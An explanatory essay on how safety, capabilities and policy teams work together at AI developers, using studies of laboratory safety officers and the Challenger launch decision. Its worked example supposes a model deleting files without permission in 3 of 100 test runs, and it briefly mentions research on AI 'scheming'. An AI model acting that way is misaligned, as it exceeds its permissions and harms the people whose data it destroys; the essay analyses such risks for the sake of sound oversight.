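# How safety, capabilities and policy teams work together inside AI developers

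## Safety, capabilities and policy teams, and how sociologists study such groups

An AI developer is a company that trains large AI models and sells access to them or builds them into products. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the largest. Each employs people to make its models more capable, people to find and limit the harm those models could do, and people to deal with governments. These groups work on the same models and often disagree about whether one is ready for release, what evidence would settle the question, and who has to produce that evidence.

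Other organisations have had similar arrangements for much longer than AI developers. Universities employ radiation safety officers, banks employ risk managers, and some NASA engineers are responsible for saying when a rocket should not fly. Sociologists and historians have spent decades studying how groups like these work together without agreeing. Their concepts help in assessing whether the more careful group changes what the organisation does, which is rarely clear from company announcements.

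### The three teams

The capabilities team makes models perform better, through training, data, computing power and engineering. The safety team finds, measures or reduces the harm a model could do. Its staff try to provoke dangerous behaviour before users do, build filters and monitoring systems, and study why models act as they do. The policy team sets the company's positions on law and deals with governments, and it can also be involved in research. In *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, a former OpenAI employee describes an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who comb through papers and blog posts before publication.

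The safety, capabilities and policy teams all ultimately report to the chief executive, who is responsible for the company's revenue as well as its safety. Google DeepMind has another layer of management above its chief executive because it belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Google also has its own policy staff. Lower down, team names and managers change often enough that a person's job is a better guide than the organisation chart. The chart is mainly useful for checking whether the manager who hears a safety researcher's objection is also responsible for the launch date.

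Many people cross between safety and capabilities work. Dario Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, led research at OpenAI while it built the language model GPT-3, and now runs Anthropic. John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and worked on ChatGPT's training, left for Anthropic in 2024 to focus on alignment, the problem of getting models to act as people intend. The two jobs draw on the same skills, so the teams differ less in education than, say, physicists and radio engineers do, and much of the difference between them comes from what each team has to worry about.

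In any of these organisations, the cautious side is the group whose job is to slow, change or stop work it judges unsafe, or who believe they should. At an AI developer, this is usually the safety team, but a capabilities researcher can also object to a launch, and policy staff may want a delay for their own reasons.

### Different ways of knowing

Karin Knorr Cetina, a sociologist who spent years observing laboratories, used the term "epistemic culture" for a group's shared way of making knowledge: its methods, its standards of evidence and what it treats as error. She compared particle physicists with molecular biologists. The physicists worked in huge collaborations around a single detector and put much of their effort into understanding the detector's own faults, such as background signals and the limits of what it could register. The molecular biologists worked at benches, alone or in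 small groups. When a procedure failed, they seldom investigated why, and instead changed something and tried again until it worked. Each habit suits its setting, because a bench experiment can be repeated quickly and at little expense, but it isn't practical to rebuild a detector whenever a signal looks odd.

A capabilities team can often work like the biologists, since a training change either raises a score or doesn't. Safety work tends to be less like theirs. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) distinguishes the two fields along two axes. The first is what researchers have to demonstrate: mainstream AI research shows that a system can do something, while safety research has to show that nobody can make the system do something. The second is whether average or worst outcomes matter. These axes are independent, so a team might look for hazards but report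 only how often they occur on average, which would hide a rare disaster.

Navaie builds this contrast from published literature and from fields such as aviation, without observing any company's teams. The contrast is a better description of what safety research ought to do than of what it does. In Navaie's pilot check of ten alignment papers, nine discussed their limitations, four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and none pointed to an independent check of its central claim. Ten papers coded by one person are weak evidence, but they are a reason not to assume that safety staff always work to the stricter standard.

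### Trading without agreeing

In *Trading Zone*, the historian of physics Peter Galison draws on anthropologists' studies of trade between peoples with little in common to explain how groups with different standards work together. Two groups can agree on rules of exchange even when the goods mean quite different things to each of them. Galison calls the setting in which they do this a trading zone.

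His main example is the wartime radar laboratory that opened at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in late 1940. Radar used microwaves, whose wavelength is about the size of ordinary electrical components, so the radio engineers' usual calculations failed. Physicists could start from the fundamental equations of electromagnetism, but solving them afresh for every metal cavity was impractical. The solution was an old engineering method called the equivalent circuit. An engineer replaces a complicated part, on paper, with a simple imaginary circuit that gives the same output for the same input, and ignores what happens inside the part. The physicist Julian Schwinger and his colleagues worked out such circuits for microwaves. Engineers could then calculate with them in the familiar way, and neither group had to take up the other's discipline.

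Sharing a room helped people from different groups work together. An experimental physicist at the laboratory complained that seminars lacked detail and that written reports were "either too detailed or simply unread", so he wanted the groups to work side by side.

The trade was also unequal. Galison points out in *Trading with the Enemy* that physicists from the most powerful universities controlled the radar programme, and radio engineers had much lower standing. Yet Schwinger kept the engineers' habit of relating inputs to outputs and ignoring the rest. After the war he used it to get finite predictions out of quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and matter interact. The engineers had changed how a physicist thought despite their lower standing, which is a reason not to infer influence from who was in charge.

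A trading zone can be very small. Around 1990, two Norwegian mathematicians and a group of string theorists each calculated how many curves of a certain kind fit on a particular surface. The mathematicians got 2,682,549,425 and the physicists got 317,206,375. Neither group understood the other's methods, but both could see that the numbers differed. The mathematicians later found an error in their computer program, and the corrected program gave the physicists' answer. Joint papers and conferences followed. One number was enough to start this exchange, partly because both groups accepted that the question had one right answer.

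Groups often work together without a shared value. *Trading Plans* (Galison 2013) describes duck hunters and conservationists who joined forces to keep developers off a wetland near New York City. They still disagreed about hunting and nature, but they managed to act together by leaving out the question of why the land deserved protection.

Groups that trade also need something to exchange. Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, studied the early years of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley, where professional zoologists depended on amateur collectors and administrators who had different reasons for caring about the museum. Standardised methods helped these groups work together. A collector who recorded a catch in the museum's way produced something a zoologist could use, whatever the collector thought it was for. The groups also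 relied on what Star and Griesemer call boundary objects, which each group can adapt to its own purposes while they remain recognisably the same thing. For example, a collector might use a map of California to find a good campsite, and a zoologist might use it to see where one habitat ends and another begins.

Star and Griesemer distinguish four kinds:

- repositories, such as a collection of specimens
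- ideal types, such as a diagram that matches no single case exactly
- coincident boundaries, such as a map outline that each group fills in differently
- standardised forms

A plainer name for all of these is shared artifacts. At an AI developer, they include test suites, risk reports and launch checklists. Whoever designs one decides how everyone else's knowledge is presented in it.

People can also carry knowledge between teams. *Integrating Ethicists and Social Scientists into Cutting Edge Research and Technological Development* (Gorman, Calleja-López and colleagues, 2013) describes interactional expertise, which means knowing a field's language well enough to discuss its research without being able to do it. The sociologist Harry Collins acquired this expertise among physicists who study gravitational waves. In a blind test, a physicist from the field questioned Collins and a real specialist,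 and picked Collins as the physicist slightly more often. Safety researchers who have trained models themselves start with more than interactional expertise, since they can also do the work.

### When one side dominates

This trade is often involuntary, although the word suggests otherwise. Collins, with the sociologist Robert Evans and the psychologist Michael Gorman, sorted trading zones by whether the parties co-operate freely or under coercion, and by whether they end up with one culture or keep several. The examples in the table are hypothetical and set inside an AI developer.

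| | Groups keep separate cultures | Groups end in one culture |
|---|---|---|
| **Co-operative** | Fractionated: both teams use the same test results and go on reading them differently | Inter-language: staff learn both kinds of work and form a new speciality with its own vocabulary |
| **Coerced** | Enforced: engineers fill in a safety form because they must, and think no differently afterwards | Subversive: safety staff come to judge a model by the launch team's measures, because no others get a hearing |

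A collaboration can change type over time, and a zone of one type can contain smaller zones of another. For example, two researchers might cooperate willingly inside a company whose launch process is coercive.

Andrew Barry, Georgina Born and Gisa Weszkalnys spent eighteen months studying climate research, ethnographers who work for computer companies, and projects that combine art with science. They found three modes of interdisciplinary work, which differ in purpose. In the integrative mode, fields merge their methods into something new. In the service mode, one field fills gaps for another that has already set the problem. In the antagonistic mode, people enter a collaboration because they object to how the established field works. For safety work, it seems wrong to treat integration as the ideal and conflict as a breakdown, as many accounts of interdisciplinary work do, because a team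 that never opposes a launch may have slipped into the service mode.

The two schemes can be combined to define dominance: one side decides which evidence counts, and the other can neither refuse to take part nor change that rule. The weaker side may survive as a service department or lose its own standards altogether. Either can happen even when the two sides are friendly and share documents. The definition applies to both sides, so a safety office that could block any project without giving reasons would dominate the engineers.

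### An illustration: three failures in a hundred runs

Suppose a developer gives a new model the same kind of task 100 times, and in 3 of the runs the model does something dangerous, such as deleting files without permission.

The observed failure rate is 3%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.6% to 8.5%. If the true rate were at the lower limit, three or more failures would occur in only 2.5% of such tests, and if it were at the upper limit, three or fewer would occur in only 2.5%. A million uses would bring 30,000 failures at a true rate of 3%, about 6,000 at the lower limit and about 85,000 at the upper limit. These estimates assume that the test runs resemble real use.

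The capabilities team might focus on the 97 of 100 runs that the model completed safely. If the previous model failed 6 times in 100, that looks like progress, though with samples this small the difference could easily be luck. The team would naturally treat the three failures as bugs, patch the model and run the test again. It might also object that the testers chose unusually difficult tasks, which would be a fair point if true.

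The safety team would probably start with the records of the three failed runs and the upper end of the confidence interval. If an attacker can trigger the behaviour on purpose, the average rate hardly matters. A rerun with no failures would not be conclusive either, because zero failures in 100 runs still leaves a 95% interval that reaches 3.6%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 runs without a failure.

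The policy team may care more about the type of harm than the rate. It would want to know whether the behaviour breaks a public commitment, such as one in the company's frontier safety framework. These published rules set out which safeguards are required, given what a model can do, before training or release continues. The team would also ask whether the law requires a report, and how "fails 3% of the time" would look in a newspaper.

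Finding an error in somebody's program ended the Norwegian mathematicians' argument, but it will not end this one, because nobody here disputes the count. The outcome depends on which side has the burden of proof. 100 runs are too few to justify stopping if work goes ahead until someone shows it to be unsafe, and too few to justify going on if work waits until someone shows it to be safe.

### What counts as influence

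Suppose the company postpones the launch by a month and loses customers to a competitor. If it postponed because of the three failures, the safety team had influence, meaning that something the cautious side said or did changed a decision to the other side's disadvantage. If late computing hardware would have delayed the launch anyway, the safety team's memo had no influence on the delay.

The condition that someone must give something up excludes easy cases, in which everyone gains from the change. Gorman and colleagues describe one such case. Erik Fisher, a humanities scholar placed in an engineering laboratory, asked a researcher about his choices, which led him to try a different chemical compound. The new compound raised the yield and fouled the instruments less. The researcher had every reason to welcome the change, so we can learn little from the episode about how he would have responded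 if Fisher had asked him to give something up.

This strict test will undercount. It misses easy improvements that prevent harm, and dangerous projects that nobody proposes because everyone expects a refusal. It still seems better than the usual alternatives, such as headcount and budget. A company can hire a hundred safety researchers and launch on the planned date regardless of what they find. A large safety budget may pay for work that the capabilities team wanted anyway, such as making a model follow instructions. One person with stop authority, meaning the formal power to halt a launch or a training run, might matter more than either, as might someone whom engineers consult by choice.

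Published papers mislead in a different way, because the company decides what to publish. The former OpenAI employee cited by Transformer said that most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look, and that researchers avoided projects they did not expect to get cleared. A former OpenAI researcher said that claims about how good AI will be face a "much, much lower bar" than claims about its downsides. If they are right, a company could keep a finding internal even though it changed a launch, and issue a press release for a paper that had no effect.

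### What outsiders can see

Evidence about these decisions is limited. Most of it comes from the companies or from people who have left them, and both have reasons to favor a particular account of events. Systematic research has to rely on whoever agrees to talk.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they invited. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven participants worked at frontier AI companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), and four had left such companies. Nine were academics, and the rest came from other firms and non-profits. The interviews were about the prospect of AI systems doing AI research, which 20 of the 25 participants named among the most severe and urgent risks.

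Field and colleagues found an epistemic divide between companies and universities. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism and in which talk of runaway progress can damage a researcher's reputation. Company researchers had watched models improve up close and had seen earlier objections proved wrong. They said that their leaders raised the risks unprompted and encouraged staff to discuss them. Participants also mentioned that people who believe in fast progress tend to join the companies, and sceptics said that firms have reason to exaggerate to please investors.

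The study has a large gap on the question of who changes decisions. It lists all eleven current and former company staff only as research scientists, so a reader cannot compare safety researchers with capabilities researchers, and it lists no participants as working in policy. It is a good sign when leaders encourage open discussion, but doing so requires very little of a company. The sample was not random, and a single researcher developed the interview codes.

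In one exchange relevant to shared artifacts, participants disagreed about "red lines", thresholds that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments. A forecaster at a non-profit argued that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less well it captures the risk it was meant to capture. A former company researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Both remarks could apply to the 3-in-100 test. A fixed limit of, say, 1% would be easy to check and hard to argue with, but it might measure the wrong thing.

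Transformer has reported on the wider AI safety community. Its reporting is based on interviews and falls short of ethnography, in which a researcher spends months among the people under study. It describes a small world centred on London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where researchers, funders and company staff are often friends, housemates or partners. Many publish first on the web forum LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, and skip academic journals, which they consider too slow. Historians treat separate places to publish as one sign of a distinct scientific community, so the safety side does seem to have its own culture despite the exchange between teams.

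That closeness lets information move quickly, but it may also let weak claims pass without much challenge. Transformer cites a group of researchers who compared studies of "scheming" by AI models with the ape-language research of fifty years ago, in which hopeful scientists read too much into what the animals did. A capabilities team that wants to dismiss a safety result can use this comparison, and sometimes the argument will be a good one. Transformer's reporting calls for some caution because its main funder, Coefficient Giving, is also one of the largest funders of AI safety work. David Krueger, whose criticisms of the community run through the article, also co-authored the interview study, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

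## Radiation and biosafety officers in university laboratories

Some universities have let researchers watch their safety staff for years, so the evidence on those staff is much better than anything available on AI developers. In *To Hive or to Hold?* (2015), the management scholar Ruthanne Huising compared health physicists, who oversaw radioactive materials, with biosafety officers, who oversaw viruses, toxins and other biological materials. Both groups worked at one American university, given the pseudonym Eastern. Of Eastern's more than 500 laboratories, 71 used both kinds of material and so dealt with both groups. Huising shadowed the groups five days a week for four months, returned several days a month over another 22 months, and conducted 61 interviews.

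### Two offices with the same powers

Both groups had formal authority, which is the right to give instructions that comes with a post, a rule or a law. Social scientists whom laboratories have taken in without a safety mandate lack this authority. A laboratory needed an internal licence to work with either kind of material, and the head of each office chaired the committee that approved research plans. Staff in both offices had similar degrees and professional accreditation. In 50 years of records, Huising found no accident or mistake that had upset the arrangement.

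The offices differed in which jobs they kept. The health physicists, who started in 1949, did everything themselves, including collecting waste and cleaning up spills. The biosafety officers, who started in 1977, kept the expert work of reviewing research plans, assigning risk levels, training researchers and inspecting laboratories once a year. They left waste, supplies and emergencies to contractors, maintenance staff and the laboratories. Huising attributes this difference to the preferences of each office's founders. Other universities divide the work differently, so neither the law nor the materials required these arrangements.

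For decades the difference hardly mattered. Then, in 1999, the federal Environmental Protection Agency inspected Eastern and found no major violations, but the inspectors were alarmed that nobody could explain who kept the laboratories compliant or how. Eastern signed a consent decree, a settlement that spared it fines if it built a formal management system. The agency was mostly concerned with chemicals and had no complaint about either office, but Eastern applied the new system to both.

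Under the plan, academic departments would take over routine compliance, and the two offices would write their knowledge into manuals and checklists and advise from a distance. Each department hired a coordinator, and a new manager got formal authority over both offices. The health physicists and biosafety officers cooperated only superficially and refused to write anything down. The managers did not know enough to write the manuals and checklists themselves. But researchers' complaints could now reach the managers through the coordinators and meetings. *The Erosion of Expert Control Through Censure Episodes* (Huising, 2014) traces how new roles like these opened the experts' practices to questioning and eventually took away their legitimacy.

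### How the health physicists got compliance

The health physicists did a lot of what doctors in training call "scut work", menial jobs that don't need their expertise. At least every two weeks they came in unannounced with a Geiger counter and took wipe samples from floors and sinks. One of those who lay under a bench to check a sink trap had a doctorate in nuclear medicine. The health physicists also took away radioactive waste and delivered bags and containers.

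On these visits, the officers learned things that were not in any research plan. A health physicist who had worked at Eastern for 40 years looked for people who seemed tense and visited their laboratories more often, because people close to publishing made mistakes. His colleagues learned which researchers had slept through the training, which ones had to be threatened, and which ones would respond to being teased in front of others.

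The visits also let the health physicists do favours. When building work forced a demanding professor into a smaller space, they lent him their own laboratory and moved his refrigerators. In return he told them about the faculty and its departments, and one health physicist called this information invaluable. None of this gave them much status, and a faculty member introduced one health physicist to a laboratory as someone "here to tell you about some bullshit".

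The officers gained relational authority, the ability to get people to comply willingly, through regular contact and useful work. One health physicist found a contaminated hypodermic needle loose in the trash. A researcher protested that the laboratory had been told to dispose of needles this way and that the training was confusing. The health physicist listened, left a proper container, and told the researchers to pick the needles out of the bag themselves. His office retrained the laboratory within a week, and no manager heard about the incident.

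### How the biosafety officers lost their work

The biosafety officers knew a lot of science but much less about bench work. They read journals such as *Cell* and *The Lancet* to keep up with the laboratories they oversaw, and wanted researchers to see them as peers. But when a new graduate student asked one of them where to put a needle contaminated with both blood and radioisotopes, the officer gave a wrong answer. The manager of a new research institute sat through 90 minutes of spoken requirements, learned that no written instructions existed, and left with a list of 19 things to do.

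Needles and broken glass caused the worst trouble. The contractor who collected this waste would take it only in lined red boxes left in the corridor. Researchers were unsure what belonged in the boxes, and outside one laboratory the emptied boxes stood for so long that students used them for garbage. The biosafety officers issued reprimands for these faults at the annual inspection. Angry researchers complained to the managers, who moved the job from the biosafety officers to the health physicists and gave them more staff and money.

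Both offices required laboratory doors to be kept closed, and this rule offers the best comparison between them. Researchers hated it. One said she would have to get up and close a door about 40 times a day, and that opening doors with chemicals in her hands made a spill more likely. A health physicist who met these complaints agreed that the rule was a nuisance but insisted on it, and looked in over the next two days to check. The biosafety officers cited open doors once a year and did not know how unpopular the rule was. When department coordinators asked which regulation required it, the biosafety officers admitted that none did and that it rested on their professional judgment. Eastern then dropped the rule and replaced the signs.

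| | Health physicists | Biosafety officers |
|---|---|---|
| Menial work | Did it themselves | Left it to contractors, maintenance staff and laboratories |
| Time in each laboratory | Two or three visits a month | Annual inspection and training |
| Main contacts | Everyone at the bench | Professors and a designated contact |
| Complaints Huising recorded | 7 | 13 |
| Complaints that reached managers | 0 | 11 |

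Twenty complaints are not many, and some of the gap may exist because the health physicists took chores off researchers' hands, leaving them less to complain about. That cannot explain the results for doors, because the rule was equally annoying whoever enforced it.

A bigger limitation is that the comparison shows the health physicists kept control of their own work, not that they made laboratories safer. Huising reports that before the reorganisation the two approaches had produced no difference in recorded accidents or failures.

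Huising also names several conditions behind the result. Complaints could hurt the biosafety officers only once there was a way for them to reach managers. The researchers outranked both offices and did not want to take over safety work. Huising leaves open what happens when the two sides have equal status, which is closer to the situation at an AI developer.

### The scientists' side

Evans and Silbey (2021), in *Co-Opting Regulation*, studied safety rules from the scientists' point of view. Joelle Evans spent 17 months in a laboratory of 41 people who studied blood diseases and cancer. From 230 episodes involving hazardous materials, Evans and Silbey identified 33 recurring practices and asked what each one protected. The law mainly protected people's bodies and the environment, but the scientists also worried about contaminating their experiments and losing trust in one another.

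Fifteen of the practices protected all four, and everyone expected strict compliance with them. One was the legally required logbook for radioactive materials, which was meant to let the university and the authorities check on the laboratory. The scientists also used it to check on each other. When a researcher found an unrecorded radioactive spill in an oven he had bought with his own grant, he emailed the whole laboratory and threatened to raise it at the next meeting. The person responsible came forward and had to repeat the training.

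Where less was at stake, experienced scientists used their own judgment. Many wore a lab coat only for especially dangerous work, so colleagues took a coat as a warning to keep away. A new doctoral student who always wore one got sarcastic remarks. Scientists often cleaned up spills without calling the safety staff, because their arrival would stop work and embarrass whoever had made the mess. Before the annual inspection, a senior scientist used a marked stick to check that nothing stood within 18 inches of the ceiling, as the fire rules required. The clutter gradually came back after the inspection.

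This supports Huising's finding that formal rules depend on people who know the daily work, but it makes it less clear who has authority. At Eastern, researchers gave way to a health physicist. In Evans and Silbey's laboratory, the scientists took over the rules that suited them and kept control, while the safety officers came mostly for training and inspections.

It also suggests that the health physicists may have had an easier job, because scientists already want their colleagues to be careful with radiation. But the scientists were just as strict about a virus that could infect humans and about needle disposal, both of which a biosafety officer would oversee. So the material alone probably doesn't explain the difference between the two offices. The door rule is again the best evidence for relational authority, since the researchers at Eastern saw no benefit to themselves in it.

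Evans and Silbey credit the scientists' discretion with producing a resilient local safety culture, but they have no accident figures to test this. *Rank Has Its Privileges* (Basbug, Cavicchi and Silbey, 2022) opens with a case that makes the habit of mocking lab coats look worse. In December 2008 Sheri Sangji, a 23-year-old technician at the University of California, Los Angeles, spilled a chemical that set fire to her sweater. She was not wearing a lab coat, and died 18 days later. University inspectors had reported two months earlier that people in that laboratory were not wearing their coats, and nobody had followed up.

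### Could they have stopped an experiment?

A friendly relationship with a health physicist can persuade a researcher to close a door, which takes a few seconds, but it is much less clear that it would persuade a professor to give up a research programme when that could mean losing years of work and a grant. Huising describes no case in which a health physicist refused a licence or shut down a project.

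The closest example is a meeting about moving several biology laboratories. After 70 minutes, the professors had learned that they would have to hire expensive outside technicians to move their chemical and biological materials. A health physicist then offered to pack and move everything radioactive if the laboratories stopped using it two days beforehand. He had only a small influence on the work, since the pause affected just some of it, was short, and came with a service the researchers badly wanted.

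Professors also have strong reasons to resist anything larger. DCHAS's *Constructing Consequences* (2021), about the same university, describes how regulators see mismanagement, "if not anarchy", in what faculty regard as academic freedom.

The best-funded professors seem to be the hardest to restrain. Basbug, Cavicchi and Silbey analysed 5,057 safety violations that inspectors recorded in 236 laboratories at a research university in the eastern United States between 2006 and 2010. Laboratories averaged 6.6 violations a year. They estimate that a laboratory whose funding rose from below the university's median to the top 5% had about 5.6 more. Tenured professors also had more violations than untenured ones, but that difference disappeared once the analysis accounted for funding. The violations ranged from untidiness to mishandled chemical waste, so the count is a rough guide to danger.

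After repeated failures, a professor at this university received a letter warning that the university would close the laboratory and notify its federal funders if the next inspection found problems. According to Basbug and colleagues, the letter always got the laboratory cleaned up. They searched the records and found that the university had never closed a laboratory for safety violations, although it had done so for financial misconduct and scientific fraud, so it was evidently able to stop research when it wanted to. Nobody had tested whether it would carry out the threat against a well-funded professor who refused to comply.

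Personal attention worked on some senior people too. One department head kept skipping his annual safety training, so a coordinator sat with him for two hours while he completed it. He argued with the text, learned some things about chemical waste, and suggested better ways to handle biological waste. Basbug and colleagues admit that a university can't do this for everyone. After a six-year ethnography, Huising and Silbey (2011) similarly concluded in *Governing the gap* that compliance depended more on managers who paid attention to relationships than on the management system itself. These studies agree, but they are not fully independent, because Susan Silbey co-wrote three of them and has worked closely with Huising.

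### The price of being close

Health physicists preferred to deal with problems on the spot. One told Huising that when you do this, "no one complains, there is no record", and nobody outside the laboratory finds out. This works well for getting a needle out of the trash, but it makes it hard to discover that ten laboratories are making the same mistake. It also left in place the problem that had alarmed the federal inspectors in 1999, which was that the laboratories were in order but nobody could show why.

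The same privacy protected the health physicists' rules from review. Researchers asked them why doors had to stay closed if the radioactive material was already locked in a refrigerator. The question seems reasonable, but it never left the laboratory, so no manager made the health physicists answer it. Huising sees a benefit in this kind of insulation because it can keep money and politics out of expert decisions. Such insulation helps when the experts are right, but it would protect a pointless rule or a lenient officer equally well.

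Huising gives no example of a health physicist who overlooked a serious danger to keep a laboratory's goodwill. The worry is an inference from how they worked, and it applies equally to security staff placed in product teams. Gillum and Vogel (2026) report more direct testimony in *Repositioning Biosafety From a Compliance Burden to National Strategic Infrastructure*, which draws on surveys, workshops and a meeting of American biosafety professionals in March 2026. Participants said that colleagues without formal authority sometimes shape decisions through trust, but that this influence is uneven and hard to sustain across an organisation. They also described softening, delaying or withholding concerns because speaking up could damage relationships, reduce their influence or make them look obstructive.

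Gillum and Vogel want biosafety staff to have the power to halt work when nobody can manage its risks responsibly, and enough independence from their institutions to use it. They argue that reporting lines matter more than appeals for a better safety culture, because those lines determine whether a biosafety officer has access to the leadership at all. The profession they argue for would gain from the change, and they don't count how often staff hold back a warning. Still, their admission that staff do so is easier to believe because it reflects badly on the people who made it.

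## NASA engineers and launch decisions

Some biosafety staff want the power to halt dangerous work. A NASA contractor had that power in practice on the night of 27 January 1986, when its engineers advised against launching the space shuttle Challenger, but before midnight its managers overruled them and recommended the launch.

The contractor, Morton Thiokol, made the shuttle's two solid rocket boosters. Each booster was a stack of steel segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against the burning gas inside. Challenger took off the next morning. A joint in the right-hand booster leaked, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. All seven people on board died. The record of the launch decision is unusually full because the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission, questioned the people who had argued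 about it.

### The teleconference

The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). Cold rubber is stiff, and Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, compared the effect to shoving a brick rather than a sponge into a crack. Each joint had to seal within a fraction of a second after ignition. Boisjoly feared that a cold ring would move too slowly, and that by then the joint would have opened too far for the backup ring to work. After the coldest launch so far, in January 1985, when the rings were at 53°F (12°C), he had seen jet-black grease between them, a sign that hot gas had got past the first one.

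At 8.45 p.m., 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida joined a conference call. The Commission later noted that nobody had thought to invite NASA's safety staff. The engineers went through their charts, some handwritten. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, then recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F.

Lawrence Mulloy managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. He objected that no launch rule mentioned the temperature of the joints, and that Thiokol was proposing a new rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights under the old ones. With a 53°F limit, he said, NASA might have to wait until April. George Hardy, Marshall's deputy head of engineering, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. If Thiokol had kept to its recommendation, the launch would probably not have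 gone ahead that morning.

Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room, said they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued their case again with a sketch and photographs, and stopped when they saw that nobody was listening. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision among themselves. When the call resumed, one of them read out reasons for launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

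Lund had trouble explaining to the Commission why he had changed his mind. Thiokol normally had to defend its claim that the boosters were ready, but that night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". The engineers could not prove that the seal would fail, so the managers approved the launch. The Commission concluded that the managers had reversed their position to accommodate a major customer. Mason said that NASA's remarks had made little difference to him. He may have been sincere, since the burden of proof could have shifted without anyone saying so.

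The same thing happened a few hours later. Ice had formed on the launch pad, and Rockwell, which built the part of the shuttle that carried the crew, told NASA that it "cannot assure that it is safe to fly". A senior NASA engineer later said that this had not sounded like Rockwell's usual "no-go". The Commission agreed that the advice was ambiguous, but also found that NASA seemed to be asking a contractor to prove that launching was unsafe. The ice did not cause the accident.

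### What the charts left out

NASA managers asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern. He couldn't, and said only that the cold was "away from goodness in the current data base". Someone on the call pointed out that gas had also got past an O-ring on a launch at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the colder flight had left much more soot, but he had little beyond his own inspection to support this.

According to the Commission, the managers looked only at flights with damaged rings, which had occurred across the whole range of temperatures. Data on the undamaged flights was also available, and including it shows that damage was more common at lower temperatures. Rings were damaged on 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all 4 flights at 63°F or below.

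If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is 7/24 × 6/23 × 5/22 × 4/21, or about 0.3%. This overstates the evidence a little, because the line between cold and warm was drawn after the results were known. The figures also can't give the risk at 26°F, since no shuttle had flown at that temperature. But Thiokol or NASA could have used them to answer the objection about the 75°F flight, and neither had worked them out.

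The engineers' position was also harder to defend because they had chosen 53°F only as the lowest temperature they had experience of. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, could see why NASA questioned that figure, but not how it could accept a launch below 40°F, which he understood to be the lower limit for the whole motor. The two organisations had not agreed on what the 40°F limit applied to. Mulloy took it as a limit on the average temperature of the fuel, which was well above it at 55°F. McDonald thought this absurd, because so much fuel would stay warm for hours however cold the rings got.

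### What 24 safe flights prove

Mulloy argued from 24 successful flights, but at 95% confidence, the record up to January 1986 ruled out only loss rates above roughly one flight in eight. If every flight has the same chance *p* of ending in the loss of the shuttle, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁴, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 12%.

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that working engineers put the risk of losing a shuttle on a flight at around 1 in 100, while managers put it at around 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose one. NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles.

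| Chance of loss per flight | Chance of 24 safe flights in a row | Chance of two or more losses in 135 flights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (managers) | 99.98% | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in 100 (engineers) | 79% | 39% |
| 12% (upper limit from 24 flights) | 5% | Almost certain |

The 24 safe flights were little help in choosing between the two estimates, because a run of that length was likely under either. NASA would have needed about 300,000 safe flights to support the managers' figure at 95% confidence. The last column is rougher, since NASA redesigned the joints after 1986 and the risk did not stay constant. Still, only the engineers' estimate fits the final record.

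But engineers did not all agree. The manufacturer's engineers put the chance of the main engines causing a mission failure at 1 in 10,000 and Marshall's engineers put it at 1 in 300, while NASA management claimed 1 in 100,000. Engineers' estimates seem to have depended on their employer as well as their profession. Feynman preferred to start from the record of earlier solid-fuel rockets, which had failed 121 times in nearly 2,900 flights. He thought special care might get the failure rate of a single booster below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000.

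### Normalisation of deviance

Boisjoly had been willing to keep flying in warmer weather, although the rings were not working as designed. Nobody had expected hot gas to touch them. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, inspectors found that gas had eroded one by 0.053 inches. NASA and Thiokol then calculated how much damage a ring could take. By 1984 they predicted at most 0.090 inches of erosion, and a test had shown that a ring still sealed with 0.095 inches missing. Flights continued even after one in April 1985 on which gas eroded a ring in another of the booster's joints by 0.171 inches, where the predicted maximum was 0.070.

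On the eve of the Challenger launch, managers took comfort in a safety factor of three, because earlier erosion of the O-rings had gone only a third as deep as the rings could withstand. Feynman objected that this misused the term. He wrote that if a crack goes a third of the way through a beam in a new bridge, the bridge has no safety factor, because its designers did not intend the beam to crack at all.

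The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. People notice something unexpected, decide after analysis that it is acceptable, and treat it as normal the next time. In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains why the warnings did not seem alarming at the time. A damaged ring was often followed by a flight with little or no damage, so engineers thought they had fixed the problem. Some incidents looked too unusual to recur, while others became so common that they seemed to show the shuttle was working as predicted.

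Vaughan began with the more familiar explanation, that managers under schedule pressure had knowingly broken safety rules. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recalls checking the three most controversial violations in the Commission's account against NASA's own procedures and finding that all three had followed the rules. She dropped her hypothesis in the thirteenth month of the project, started again, and eventually concluded that the accident came from mistake, not misconduct.

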